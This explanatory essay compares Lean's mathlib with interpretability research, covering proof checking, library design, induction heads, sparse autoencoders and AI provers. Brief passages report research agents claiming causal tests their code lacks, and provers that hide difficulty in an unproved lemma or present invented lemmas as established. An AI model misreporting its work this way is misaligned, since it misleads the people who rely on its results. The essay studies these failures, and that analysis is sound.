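# Formal mathematics libraries as a model for interpretability research

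## What is a formal mathematics library, and why compare it with research on neural networks?

A formal mathematics library is a collection of definitions, theorems and proofs written as computer code, in which a program has checked every proof. The best known is mathlib, which hundreds of people have written over several years for a system called Lean. Because the library is code, other programs can search it, cite its theorems and add to it, and AI systems now do all three.

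Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes its mechanistic branch as the study of causal, scientific explanations of artificial neural networks. Researchers publish these explanations as papers, diagrams and lists of labelled network parts, and anyone who wants to rely on one has to judge the evidence themselves. Some people in the field would like its findings to be more like the contents of mathlib, so that a machine could check them and later work could build on them. How reasonable that is depends on what a machine does when it checks a proof.

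### Statement, proof and check

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code and a program checks them mechanically. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes the check as a comparison of every step with axioms and previously established results, under the rules of logic. Mathematicians call the work of rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language formalization. Here is a complete Lean proof that the order of addition makes no difference for natural numbers:

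```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  induction b with
  | zero => rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.zero_add]
  | succ n ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, Nat.succ_add, ih]
```

The statement is the part of the first line before `:=`. It names the theorem, declares that a and b are natural numbers, and gives the claim.

The indented lines are a proof by induction on b, which means showing that the claim holds for b = 0, and that if it holds for some number n, it also holds for n + 1. For b = 0, two facts already in Lean, a + 0 = a and 0 + a = a, reduce both sides to a. For n + 1, the proof may assume a + n = n + a, under the name `ih`. Two more known facts turn the goal a + (n + 1) = (n + 1) + a into (a + n) + 1 = (n + a) + 1, and `ih` then turns the left side into the right. Commands such as `rw` (short for "rewrite") are called tactics, which are instructions for building a proof.

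To check the proof, Lean runs the tactics and produces a single program, the proof term. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, then accepts or rejects that term. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) distinguishes the text of the file, which is what somebody typed, from the proof term, which is the derivation that the text describes. In Lean's logic every statement is a type, roughly as "integer" and "list of names" are types in programming languages, and a proof is a program of that type. Verifying the proof therefore means checking that the program has the right type, as *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains. If you delete `ih` from the last line, Lean reports an unsolved goal and does not accept the theorem.

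The kernel applies the same rules to a proof term whether a professor, a student or a language model produced it, so nobody needs to trust the author. But the check establishes only that the statement follows, not that it is what its author meant or that it was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify even a statement as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

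### What a library adds

Once the kernel has accepted `add_swap`, any later proof can cite it by name:

```
theorem swap_all (a b c : Nat) : (a + b) + c = c + (b + a) := by
  rw [add_swap a b, add_swap (b + a) c]
```

The first citation swaps a and b, and the second swaps their sum with c. Each time, Lean checks that the statement of `add_swap` fits the terms it is applied to, without repeating the induction. A theorem whose proof runs to thousands of lines is just as easy to cite, and whoever cites it needs to understand only its statement.

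*The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020) describes mathlib as an effort to build one unified library as a basis for research-level mathematics. Such a library is valuable partly because it changes whom mathematicians have to trust. No researcher can personally verify every result on which new work depends, so most rely on papers by people they know or in journals they respect. The Simons Foundation article argues that they can confidently build on a formalized result wherever it appeared. It gives the example of the prime number theorem, a result well over a century old that participants in a 2025 workshop finished formalizing. Nobody doubted the theorem, but the formalization left definitions and smaller proved results (lemmas) that later researchers can use, and these were the workshop's lasting product.

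Mathlib is hard to read. According to *The Shape of Math To Come*, mathematicians look up their own field in it and understand nothing, and the library was never meant to teach. Its names and lemmas also change between versions, so a proof compiles only with the version it was written for.

### Interpretability on one example

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each position in the text has a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) then transform the vector at each position separately.

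Suppose the text so far is "Marta Kovac opened the letter. Then Marta", and each word is one token. A trained model will often give "Kovac" a high probability as the next word, even if the name never occurred in its training data. A known mechanism for this is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. First, a head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to the vector at each position, so the vector at "Kovac" includes the information that the previous token was "Marta". Then, at the second "Marta", the induction head puts most of its attention on positions with that information. It copies the identity of the token it finds there, "Kovac", which raises the probability of "Kovac" as the next word.

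The mark is a feature, a direction or unit inside a network that researchers take to represent one recognisable thing, here the fact that the previous token was "Marta". The two heads and the path between them form a circuit, a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit claim also implies that the parts of the network it leaves out, here the other heads and the MLPs, matter little to that behaviour.

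Researchers test such claims by patching, which means overwriting some of the network's internal values to see what they contribute. In this case, they can run the model on a second text, "Elena Kovac opened the letter. Then Marta". The mark at "Kovac" is now "preceded by Elena", so the induction head finds no match for "Marta". They then repeat the first run, replacing the earlier head's output at "Kovac" with its output from the second run and changing nothing else. If the circuit claim is right, the probability of "Kovac" should fall, although the first text still contains "Marta Kovac". Conversely, writing the "preceded by Marta" mark into the run on the Elena text should make "Kovac" more likely.

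So far the example has assumed that somebody knows which direction in the vector carries the mark. Usually nobody does at the outset, because single units inside a network tend to respond to many unrelated things. The common remedy is to train a replacement network, a sparser network that stands in for part of the model so that people can read its features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two main kinds. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector h at some layer and tries to reproduce it:

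$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W_{dec}\,\phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}) + b_{dec} \approx h$$

The matrix W_enc maps the vector to a much larger number of units, and the function φ and a penalty during training keep nearly all of them at zero for any given input. W_dec then rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero units. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. At the word "Kovac", a good sparse autoencoder might have a handful of active features, including one that fires whenever the preceding token is "Marta". That feature's label comes from an automatic summary of the texts that activate it.

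The ≈ in the formula concerns faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation, a circuit or a replacement network matches what the model computes. If the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loses the "preceded by Marta" mark, its list of features will omit what the induction head uses, and a researcher working from that list will misdescribe the model. A two-head circuit is also unfaithful if a third head does the same copying. Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation good. Gross points out in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on proofs about networks, that a full record of the model's computation on every relevant input is perfectly faithful but useless for many purposes because it is far too long.

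### The hope behind the comparison

AI systems advanced quickly in mathematics once results were in a form that a machine could check and reuse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that a prover built on a language model reads what a proof still has to show, generates a next step, and uses a proof checker to find out whether the proof has progressed. Wrong steps waste little besides computing time, since no person has to read them. Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into formal code, adds to the material in this form, and *AIProver* (2026) treats it as the key to recent successes such as Anthropic's complete formalization of Fermat's last theorem. If findings about neural networks took a comparable form, AI could do more of the work of finding them.

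In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that automated discovery deserves trust when a verifier, not the model's own judgment, decides what counts as a result. Their purest example is Lean, and they then ask what could fill its role in fields that have no such verifier.

Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments run entirely on computers, many claims can be tested causally, and the tools already exist. Tan sees reviewing and trusting the agents' reports as the bottleneck. Some agents claim to have disabled parts of a network to test a finding when their code contains no such test. Human researchers' findings can also be hard to trust. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that explained the same model on the same task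 with contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations appeared valid. By contrast, Lean's kernel could not accept both of two contradictory theorems unless the logic or the kernel itself were at fault.

The closest thing to a mathlib for interpretability is a library proposed in Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*. AI systems would contribute theorems to this open Lean library, and applied researchers could use it for reference. The funding proposal justifies using the kernel on the grounds that unverified automation produces long derivations that look convincing but contain subtle errors. The first question on its list is how many attention heads a network needs to represent a given Boolean function, a rule that turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. This question is about attention in general, and its answer would be ordinary mathematics.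 It is harder to verify a claim about the induction head in one particular trained model, because the head's behaviour depends on the numbers that training produced, and somebody must first decide for which texts the claim should hold and how large an effect counts.

Gross works on these harder claims. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), he argues that a proof about a model's performance would give automated interpretability a target it could not meet by cheating. He contrasts this with an early OpenAI project in which one language model labeled the neurons of another. The labels were interesting, but it was hard to know how far to trust them. Somani, in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wants formally verified descriptions of parts of a network, each exact on a limited set of inputs, though he takes the debugging of large software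 systems as his example and does not mention mathematical libraries. Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, makes a related case for AI alignment research as a whole. Its slogan is "theory unlocks higher automation", and its reasoning is that proofs help to separate real progress from apparent progress. Its founders add that their theories will be toy ones, so experiments could add confidence even to a formally proved result.

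Nobody appears to have published a developed version of the whole comparison, centred on a shared library of checked findings about trained networks, and nobody appears to have rejected it in those terms. The published doubts are about how much can be proved about models. Gross himself does not expect short, informative proofs about currently deployed models unless developers first retrain them to be easier to interpret. Where the stakes are high and people want guarantees, he would rather have an AI system write ordinary code and prove things about that code. Somani rules out proofs that a model will never produce harmful output, whatever the input, and thinks a research programme that depends on them will end in empty statements or false confidence.

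## How was mathlib built so that its results fit together?

Leonardo de Moura, a researcher at Microsoft, launched Lean in 2013 as a tool for checking software. Mathematicians began using it and asked him so many questions that he suggested they keep their own repository, according to Quanta Magazine's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future*. In the summer of 2017, much of Lean's core library moved there and became the base for mathlib. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl at Carnegie Mellon University led the project at first. Over the next two years, by the mathlib Community's count, it grew from 15,000 lines of code to 140,000, with contributions from 73 people.

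Other proof assistants had large libraries before mathlib, and some are still larger. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) puts mathlib at 1.9 million lines, compared with 3.7 million for the library of Mizar, a much older system, and 4.8 million for the main archive of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Mathlib's founders borrowed heavily from these predecessors, especially Isabelle, but organized their library differently from some of them. Users of Coq, the proof assistant most like Lean, had formalized a great deal of mathematics, but each project defined the objects it needed in its own way. Quanta Magazine compares the result to an unplanned city.

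### One repository and one definition of each concept

A group is a collection of things with an operation, such as multiplication, that combines any two of them. The operation must be associative, one element must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Nonzero fractions form a group under multiplication, and so do the ways of shuffling a deck of cards, where "multiplying" two shuffles means doing one after the other.

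Suppose two Lean users each write their own definition of a group, and each proves a hundred theorems about it. Lean treats the two definitions as different, even though they mean the same thing. Before either user can cite the other's theorems, someone has to write a translation between the definitions and use it to convert each theorem. Three definitions would make three pairs to translate between, and ten would make forty-five.

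Mathlib avoids this by keeping everything in one repository, with one agreed definition of each concept. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, a set of workshop slides, Rothgang (2026) explains that there is a single library because any part of mathematics might prove useful in combination with any other. People who want fewer constraints can publish elsewhere. Rothgang mentions LeanPool, a collection of projects outside mathlib, where duplicate or conflicting definitions are possible.

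### A hierarchy of structures

Here is a theorem about groups in Lean. It says that if a times b equals a times c, then b equals c:

```
theorem cancel {G : Type*} [Group G] (a b c : G)
    (h : a * b = a * c) : b = c := by
  rw [← inv_mul_cancel_left a b, h, inv_mul_cancel_left]
```

The proof multiplies by the inverse of a, replaces a times b with a times c, and cancels. Because `[Group G]` is in square brackets, Lean automatically looks for a group structure on G in a database of structures that contributors have registered. `Group` is a type class, a package of operations and the laws they obey, and each registered example is an instance. Once someone has registered the shuffles as a group, `cancel` applies to them without a new proof.

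Instances can also build on other instances. *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (Buzzard, Commelin and Massot, 2019) gives the example of a rule that makes pairs of elements from two groups into a group. Other rules derive weaker structures from stronger ones. If a contributor declares that the real numbers are a metric space, meaning that they have a notion of distance, Lean can derive a topology, which is a notion of which points are near each other. Every theorem about topological spaces then applies to the real numbers. By December 2019, a file that imported all of mathlib had access to 4,256 instances of 386 classes.

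Problems can arise when Lean finds the same structure by two routes. For example, given two metric spaces X and Y, Lean could define a distance on the set of pairs with one point from each, then derive a topology from that distance. It could also derive a topology on each space and combine the two. Mathematicians prove once that both routes give the same topology and then ignore the difference. Lean's search for instances cannot use such a proof. It treats two structures as the same only if unfolding their definitions makes them identical, so a theorem about one topology might fail to apply to the other.

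Mathlib's solution looks odd to a mathematician because its definition of a metric space includes a topology as well as a distance, along with a proof that the two agree. Whoever defines the distance on pairs also supplies the combined topology and uses the usual theorem to show that it agrees with the distance. This takes the same amount of mathematics as before, but both routes now give the same definition.

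### Generality, and what it costs

Mathlib's contributors usually define the most general version of a concept that people can still work with. A vector space is a collection of things that one can add together and scale by numbers from a system that allows division, such as the fractions. A module is the same, except that the number system need not allow division. In 2020 mathlib still had a separate name for vector spaces, although their definition added only the division requirement to that of a module. According to Rothgang, mathlib now has no separate definition, and one writes `Module K V` to say that V is a vector space over K. A theorem about modules therefore covers both arrows in three-dimensional space and the integers, where one cannot divide 1 by 2.

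Theorems should likewise assume as little as possible. One trick is to give a value to expressions that textbooks leave undefined. In mathlib, the integral of a non-integrable function is 0, so some theorems about integrals do not need to assume that the function is integrable. The same trick makes subtraction of natural numbers stop at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0, but Baanen and colleagues describe this as a common source of mistakes.

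Deciding how general a definition should be can take a long time. Sébastien Gouëzel, a mathematician at the University of Rennes, spent about a year on a 1,600-line definition of smooth manifolds, the class of spaces that includes curves and the surface of a ball. He told Quanta Magazine that there may be 10 or 20 ways to formalize an object that complicated. He wanted a definition general enough to state 15 applications he had in mind, but not too general to use.

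### One definition of a limit

Limits show the benefit of choosing the right level of generality. A calculus course introduces them one case at a time. The variable might be a whole number that grows without bound, as in a sequence, or a real number that approaches a point a from both sides, from the left or from the right, or that goes to +∞ or −∞. In each of these six cases, the values might approach a number, +∞ or −∞, so there are eighteen definitions. A theorem about applying one function after another would need a version for every combination of how the variable moves, which kind of limit the first function has and which kind the second has. That makes 54 versions, some with extra conditions.

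Mathlib has one definition, and it rests on an idea of the French mathematician Henri Cartan, the filter. A filter on a set X is a collection of subsets of X with three properties:

- X itself belongs to it.
- If two subsets belong to it, so does their overlap.
- If a subset belongs to it, so does every larger subset.

Informally, a filter is the collection of sets that a variable eventually enters and stays in. For a whole number n that grows without bound, the filter contains every set that leaves out only finitely many whole numbers. For a real number that goes to +∞, it contains every set that includes all numbers from some A onwards. For a real number approaching a from the right, it contains every set that includes all numbers between a and a + δ, for some positive δ. The neighbourhoods of a number b, meaning the sets that include some interval around b, also form a filter.

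Now let f be a function from X to Y, with a filter 𝓕 on X for how the variable moves and a filter 𝓖 on Y for where the values should go. The definition is:

$$f \text{ tends to } \mathcal{G} \text{ along } \mathcal{F} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{for every } V \in \mathcal{G},\; f^{-1}(V) \in \mathcal{F}$$

Here f⁻¹(V) is the set of inputs that f sends into V. This definition agrees with the textbooks. The sequence 1/(n + 1), for example, should tend to 0. Any neighbourhood V of 0 includes all the numbers between −ε and ε for some positive ε. The sequence lies in V as soon as n + 1 is greater than 1/ε, which leaves out only finitely many n, so the condition holds. The same definition covers the claim that x² goes to +∞ as x does. In that case V includes all the numbers from some positive A onwards, and x² lies in V once x is at least √A.

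The 54 theorems also become one, whose proof doesn't involve numbers, infinity or ε. Suppose f tends to 𝓖 along 𝓕, and g tends to 𝓗 along 𝓖. Let W be any set in 𝓗. Since g tends to 𝓗 along 𝓖, the set g⁻¹(W) is in 𝓖. Since f tends to 𝓖 along 𝓕, the set f⁻¹(g⁻¹(W)) is in 𝓕. This is the set of inputs that end up in W after applying f and then g, so the combined function tends to 𝓗 along 𝓕.

Hölzl brought this approach to mathlib from his earlier work in Isabelle. Its main traditional source is a treatise by Bourbaki, the collective name of a group of mostly French mathematicians. Mathlib's version differs from Bourbaki's by allowing filters that contain the empty set, which mathematicians used to exclude. Buzzard and colleagues explain that allowing them makes the theory more convenient to work with. A drawback is that students won't find the ε and δ of a first calculus course in the definition.

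### What a single advanced definition rests on

Buzzard, Commelin and Massot wanted to test whether Lean could handle the objects that research mathematicians study. They chose perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced in 2012 and which helped win him a Fields Medal in 2018. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard recalls that he and Massot had the idea independently in late 2017, and that the three began once Commelin joined the Lean chat room in 2018.

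The final definition is only a few lines of code, but it depends on many others. A perfectoid space is a special kind of adic space. An adic space is a topological space in which every open region has its own ring and every point has a way of measuring the size of the rings' elements. A ring is a system of objects that one can add and multiply, in this case much like functions on the region. To construct the rings, the team had to fill in missing limits, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between the fractions. That step uses a theorem about extending a function from part of a space to the whole, which applies when the function has a limit as its variable approaches a point while staying inside the part. The one definition of a limit also covers this case, which was not among the six above. In all, according to Quanta Magazine, the team had to combine more than 3,000 definitions and 30,000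 connections between them.

Those pieces came from different parts of mathlib, written without perfectoid spaces in mind, and they worked together with one exception. Ideals, which are certain subsets of a ring, can be added and multiplied, and mathlib already had a structure that recorded this. The team needed the same structure for a more general kind of object that includes ideals. When they added it, Lean found two structures on ideals that did not unfold to the same definition. The solution was to change mathlib so that the structure on ideals came from the general one. The maintainers accepted the change a week later, and until then the team could make hardly any progress on that part of the project. The team called this frustrating and wondered whether it would happen more often as libraries grew.

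The project proved little about perfectoid spaces. Its only example was the empty one, and even that took some work. The team also left out the theorem that two natural definitions of the topology agree, which they thought would take months to prove. They used the more convenient definition and relied on the literature for the theorem. Buzzard called the project a "gimmick", though one that got mathematicians' attention. It is still good evidence that a shared library can support a definition its authors never planned for, but weaker evidence that such a definition is useful before the surrounding theory exists.

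### The work of keeping it together

Lean's kernel checks every proof in mathlib, and people also review every contribution. Baanen and colleagues explain that a concept usually has several correct designs, some much easier to use than others. Reviewers check whether a definition is general enough, whether the library already contains the result, and whether names and style follow the conventions. Review also teaches newcomers. They can propose changes without fear of breaking other people's proofs, because Lean would report the breakage.

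Anyone can review a proposed change to mathlib. A group of experienced reviewers can recommend it for acceptance, and one of the maintainers makes the final decision. About a third of accepted changes get such a recommendation first. When Baanen and colleagues wrote, there were around 30 maintainers, most of whom also had teaching or other duties, and about 1,500 proposed changes were open. Contributors now have to disclose any use of AI.

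Programs called linters do some of the reviewers' work by flagging bad style or broken conventions. Mathlib defines 26 linters that run on each command as somebody writes it, and its dependencies add 10 more. Another 17 check the finished library. Some linters check formatting. Others catch things a reviewer could miss, such as an assumption that the proof never uses, which means the theorem is more general than its author thought. One linter looks for proofs that are likely to break later. It warns when a very specific step follows a tactic like `simp`, which simplifies a goal using lemmas from the library. If somebody later adds a lemma, `simp` may leave a different goal, and the specific step may no longer fit.

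The constant renaming and reorganizing can break code elsewhere in mathlib and in the projects that depend on it. When contributors rename a theorem, they mark the old name as deprecated and keep it for several months. Anyone who uses the old name sees a warning with the new one and can update their code before the old name is removed.

Some of the reorganization undoes decisions that once seemed sensible. Mathlib used to have classes that combined algebra with order, such as a class for number systems whose elements can be both added and compared. Every new kind of algebra then needed a version for every kind of order, and Lean had to search through all of them even when only the algebra was relevant. Yuyang Zhao separated the two and added a small class that requires them to be compatible. This cut the time Lean spent searching for instances by 20 percent and sped up compilation of the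 whole library by 6 percent. A similar change by Anne Baanen, to the classes for functions that preserve structure, reduced the work of building mathlib by 19 percent.

The biggest single job was moving mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was in practice a different language and could not run Lean 3 code. The mathlib Community had foreseen the move in 2020 but found it hard to predict how much work it would take. Carneiro wrote a program that translated the old code imperfectly, and a small group rewrote the common tactics. From late 2022, the community spent ten months porting about a million lines, roughly a dozen files a day. Where the translation did not quite work, they left a note and moved on. They finished in the summer of 2023 with well over 5,000 notes, about 1,500 of which remained in 2025.

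None of this required new mathematics. The port took so much labour because the library was a single connected whole, which is also why one coordinated effort could move all of it. Without the port, later users would have built decades of work on a language that its developers had abandoned.

### How big it is, and how connected

Counts of mathlib's contents differ by date and by method:

| Date | Source | Theorems | Definitions | Contributors |
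|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Quanta Magazine | 38,315 | 18,416 | not given |
| August 2026 | Rothgang | 285,000 | 135,000 | 770 |
| undated | Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* | 220,675 | 107,386 | 588 |

The official statistics page in the last row probably gives an older count than Rothgang's. His figure includes many definitions that were generated automatically rather than written by hand. He also counts 60 reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers. This works out to about 15,000 theorems and definitions per maintainer, up from about 3,100 in December 2019, when there were 11 maintainers.

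*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how mathlib's declarations, such as theorems and definitions, depend on each other. A snapshot from February 2026 contained 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links, each from a declaration to something it uses. Of these links, 50.9 percent cross from one namespace to another. Contributors use namespaces to group names roughly by subject, so the figure fits the idea that different areas draw on each other.

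However, Lean inserted 74.2 percent of these links automatically, for instance to record which addition a plus sign refers to, so most of them are not mathematicians citing theorems. The second most cited item in the library is the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 citations, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a classic of number theory, is not in the top 100. The results also depend on the method. *Technical Report*, an online re-analysis of a later snapshot together with nine other projects, used a tool that records more kinds of link and found that 78 percent of links cross namespaces.

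Reuse is also uneven. The re-analysis found that 38 percent of the theorems had no citations within its collection, compared with 44.8 percent in the original study. Some of these uncited theorems are results people wanted for their own sake, and others are automatic copies, such as the addition version of a theorem that Lean generates from the multiplication version. Li and colleagues report that files use a median of 1.6 percent of what they import, and that the excess slows compilation. Evidently, most entries in a shared library need not be popular, but they must be compatible so that the few somebody wants will work.

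### What mathematicians had already agreed on

Mathlib built on work done before 2017, which matters to anyone hoping to copy it in another field. Mathematicians had long agreed on what a group, a ring and a topological space are, and had written textbooks that put the results in a workable order. Scott Morrison, a mathematician who contributes to mathlib, told Quanta Magazine that adding mathematics to Lean mostly meant people translating textbooks into its language. Earlier formal libraries had also tried many of the designs mathlib uses, including filters.

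The agreement had limits. Quanta Magazine reports that large and important areas of mathematics have never been fully written down and are remembered by only a few specialists. Gouëzel found that smooth manifolds could be defined in more than one way, even though everyone knew the subject. But the choice depended mainly on convenience and generality, and mathematicians can often prove how two candidate definitions are related. Researchers who disagree about what counts as a feature in a neural network may have no such proof to settle their disagreement.

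Even the perfectoid project, which was as close to new mathematics as anyone had attempted in Lean at the time, followed written sources. The team used Bourbaki for the older material and relied mainly on unpublished lecture notes by Torsten Wedhorn for the recent part. They said the definition of an adic space would have been much harder to formalize without his notes.

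## How do AI provers learn from and search the library?

An AI prover takes a Lean statement that has the word `sorry` in place of a proof and tries to replace `sorry` with a proof. Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry`, but warns that the theorem is unfinished. Most of the strongest provers in late 2026 are general language models that edit the file, compile it, read Lean's output and edit again. They have access to Mathlib throughout.

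### The loop on a small example

Suppose a prover receives this theorem, which says that if a is at most b, then a + c is at most c + b:

```
theorem shift (a b c : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a + c ≤ c + b := by
  sorry
```

It starts by reading the goal, which Lean displays like this:

```
a b c : Nat
h : a ≤ b
⊢ a + c ≤ c + b
```

Everything above the ⊢ sign is given, and the formula after it remains to be proved. The prover then searches for lemmas about adding the same number to both sides of an inequality and finds `Nat.add_le_add_right`, which turns a proof of n ≤ m into a proof of n + k ≤ m + k. So it replaces `sorry` with `exact Nat.add_le_add_right h c`, where `exact` marks the rest of the line as the whole proof.

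Lean rejects it. The error message explains that this term proves a + c ≤ b + c, while the goal is a + c ≤ c + b. The prover can see from this that the lemma was right and that only the order of the last sum was wrong, so it adds a line to swap the two numbers:

```
theorem shift (a b c : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a + c ≤ c + b := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm c b]
  exact Nat.add_le_add_right h c
```

This version compiles, and the prover is done.

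Provers differ in how they pass Lean's feedback to the model. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud et al., 2026) inserts it into the code as comments, with the open goal just before the step that failed and the error just after it. It also saves the result of checking everything earlier in the file, which makes repeated checks roughly 9 to 14 times faster. Speed matters because provers check code many times. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) counts the steps that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took on 72 advanced theorems. In a typical run, the model tested fragments of Lean code 36 times, built the whole project 20 times and searched mathlib 62 times.

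For a long proof, the prover usually writes a sketch first, with several lemmas that still end in `sorry`, and then fills them in. The history of its work may also grow longer than the text a language model can take in at once. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) has the model stop after a fixed number of turns and submit what it has. If the proof fails, the model summarizes what it has proved and what went wrong, then continues with only that summary and the current file. One successful attempt went through 1,123 of these rounds.

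### Training text, lemma store and vocabulary

Language models learn to write Lean partly from Mathlib. Provers can cite its lemmas in their proofs, and people use its definitions to state the goals.

A model's memory of mathlib from training is unreliable, partly because the library keeps changing. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MathForm* that models working from memory tend to misuse existing definitions and cite lemmas that do not exist. Moalla and colleagues found that 42.2 percent of the failed compilations of AxProverBase, another simple prover, failed because the model tried to import a library file that did not exist. Their own system avoids this by importing all of mathlib from the start.

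A prover that searches the installed version of mathlib doesn't have to remember names. LeanDojo, which Kaiyu Yang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, was an early example. It let a program interact with Lean step by step and included a prover that used retrieval. The prover turned the current goal and each available lemma into vectors, picked the lemmas whose vectors were closest to the goal's, and gave them and the goal to a language model, which proposed the next tactic. This retrieval happened before every step, whereas current agents decide when to search. They can also choose between search engines made for Lean, such as Loogle and LeanExplore, and a plain text search of mathlib's files.

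The library supplies the vocabulary for stating a theorem, which must be in place before a prover can start. The theorem `shift` needs only numbers, addition and ≤, but nobody could have stated a theorem about smooth manifolds in mathlib's terms before Gouëzel wrote his definition. Arnal and colleagues measured how much of this vocabulary mathlib already contained for 281 theorems from advanced textbooks and lecture notes. In the median case, 65 percent of the constants mentioned directly in the statement came from mathlib. People had to write the rest, typically five declarations in 22 lines of code.

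### Why an exact check matters for learning

Suppose a prover succeeds in only 1 percent of its attempts at some theorem, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Just 69 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one correct proof. Lean identifies the correct proof among the failures without human effort. A mathematician who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need 50 hours to read all 300.

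The same proofs can improve the prover. In reinforcement learning, a program tries a task many times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Here, 300 attempts yield about three correct proofs to learn from. If a less exact judge accepted 1 percent of the wrong attempts, it would add about three wrong proofs, so about half of the training examples would be wrong. Training would then steer the prover towards the mistakes that the judge misses.

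The calculation is optimistic about repetition because it assumes a steady 1 percent chance of success on every attempt, whereas attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each of their 72 theorems. It proved 43, 44 and 43 theorems in the three runs, and 45 different theorems in total. For 69 of the 72, all three runs had the same result. The chance of success on most of these theorems was therefore close to either 0 or 1, and running the prover again added little.

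### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, learns by having Lean check its proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in *Nature* on November 12, 2025, in "Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning". They needed far more practice problems than people had formalized. A press summary by Nature Asia (2025) reports that they automatically translated 80 million statements into Lean, and that AlphaProof then learned to find proofs for them by reinforcement learning. Eighty million is about 280 times the number of theorems Rothgang counted in mathlib in August 2026. The translations did not all have to be faithful, because Lean can check a proof of a mistranslated statement too.

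*OEIS Open* (2026) describes AlphaProof as searching a tree of Lean proof steps. The tree starts at the original goal, and each branch is a tactic that might apply, leading to the goals that remain after Lean runs it. A proof is a set of steps that leaves no goals open. With ten plausible tactics at every point, a ten-step proof is one of ten billion paths, so the system depends on a neural network that has learned which branches look promising. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also learned during the attempt by generating variants of the problem and training on them in the same way before returning to the original.

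In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. This was the first time AI had reached silver-medal level in the contest. Nature Asia reports that the researchers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

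Later tests suggest that the specialised training was less essential than it seemed in 2024. AlphaProof solved 50 of a sample of 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions. Moalla and colleagues matched that score by running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, in their simple loop, with an estimated spending limit below $0.30 per problem. At $4.89 per problem, the model solved 64.

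### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) compares four versions of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that worked on unsolved problems. The basic version runs a loop like the one above with the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second can also hand individual goals to AlphaProof. The third keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these by how promising they look, and new attempts start from the better ones. The fourth version combines all of these features.

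Their example of the full version in use is a 1996 problem, one of over 1,200 in an online catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It involves two sets of whole numbers, those that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those that do so in base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from the first set and a number from the second have positive lower density, which roughly means that they always make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, once N is large enough.

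The model first predicted that the answer was no and wrote a sketch with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three in about ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model assessed this lemma as too big and split it up. One of the new lemmas was that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4, and another was that the sums leave gaps at those sizes. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

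The full version solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems available in Lean and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting what the team spent on the 344 that went unsolved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler versions on the nine solved problems. To their surprise, the basic loop also solved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, including the one about digits, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none. The comparison covers only problems the full version had already solved, so it cannot show whether the basic loop would have solved the same nine of the 353 or different ones.

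The failures show how a prover can appear to make progress without making any. Often the sketch moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`. Telling the model not to do this did not stop it. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as established results. A human reader might have accepted these arguments, but Lean did not count them as proofs because the gaps remained.

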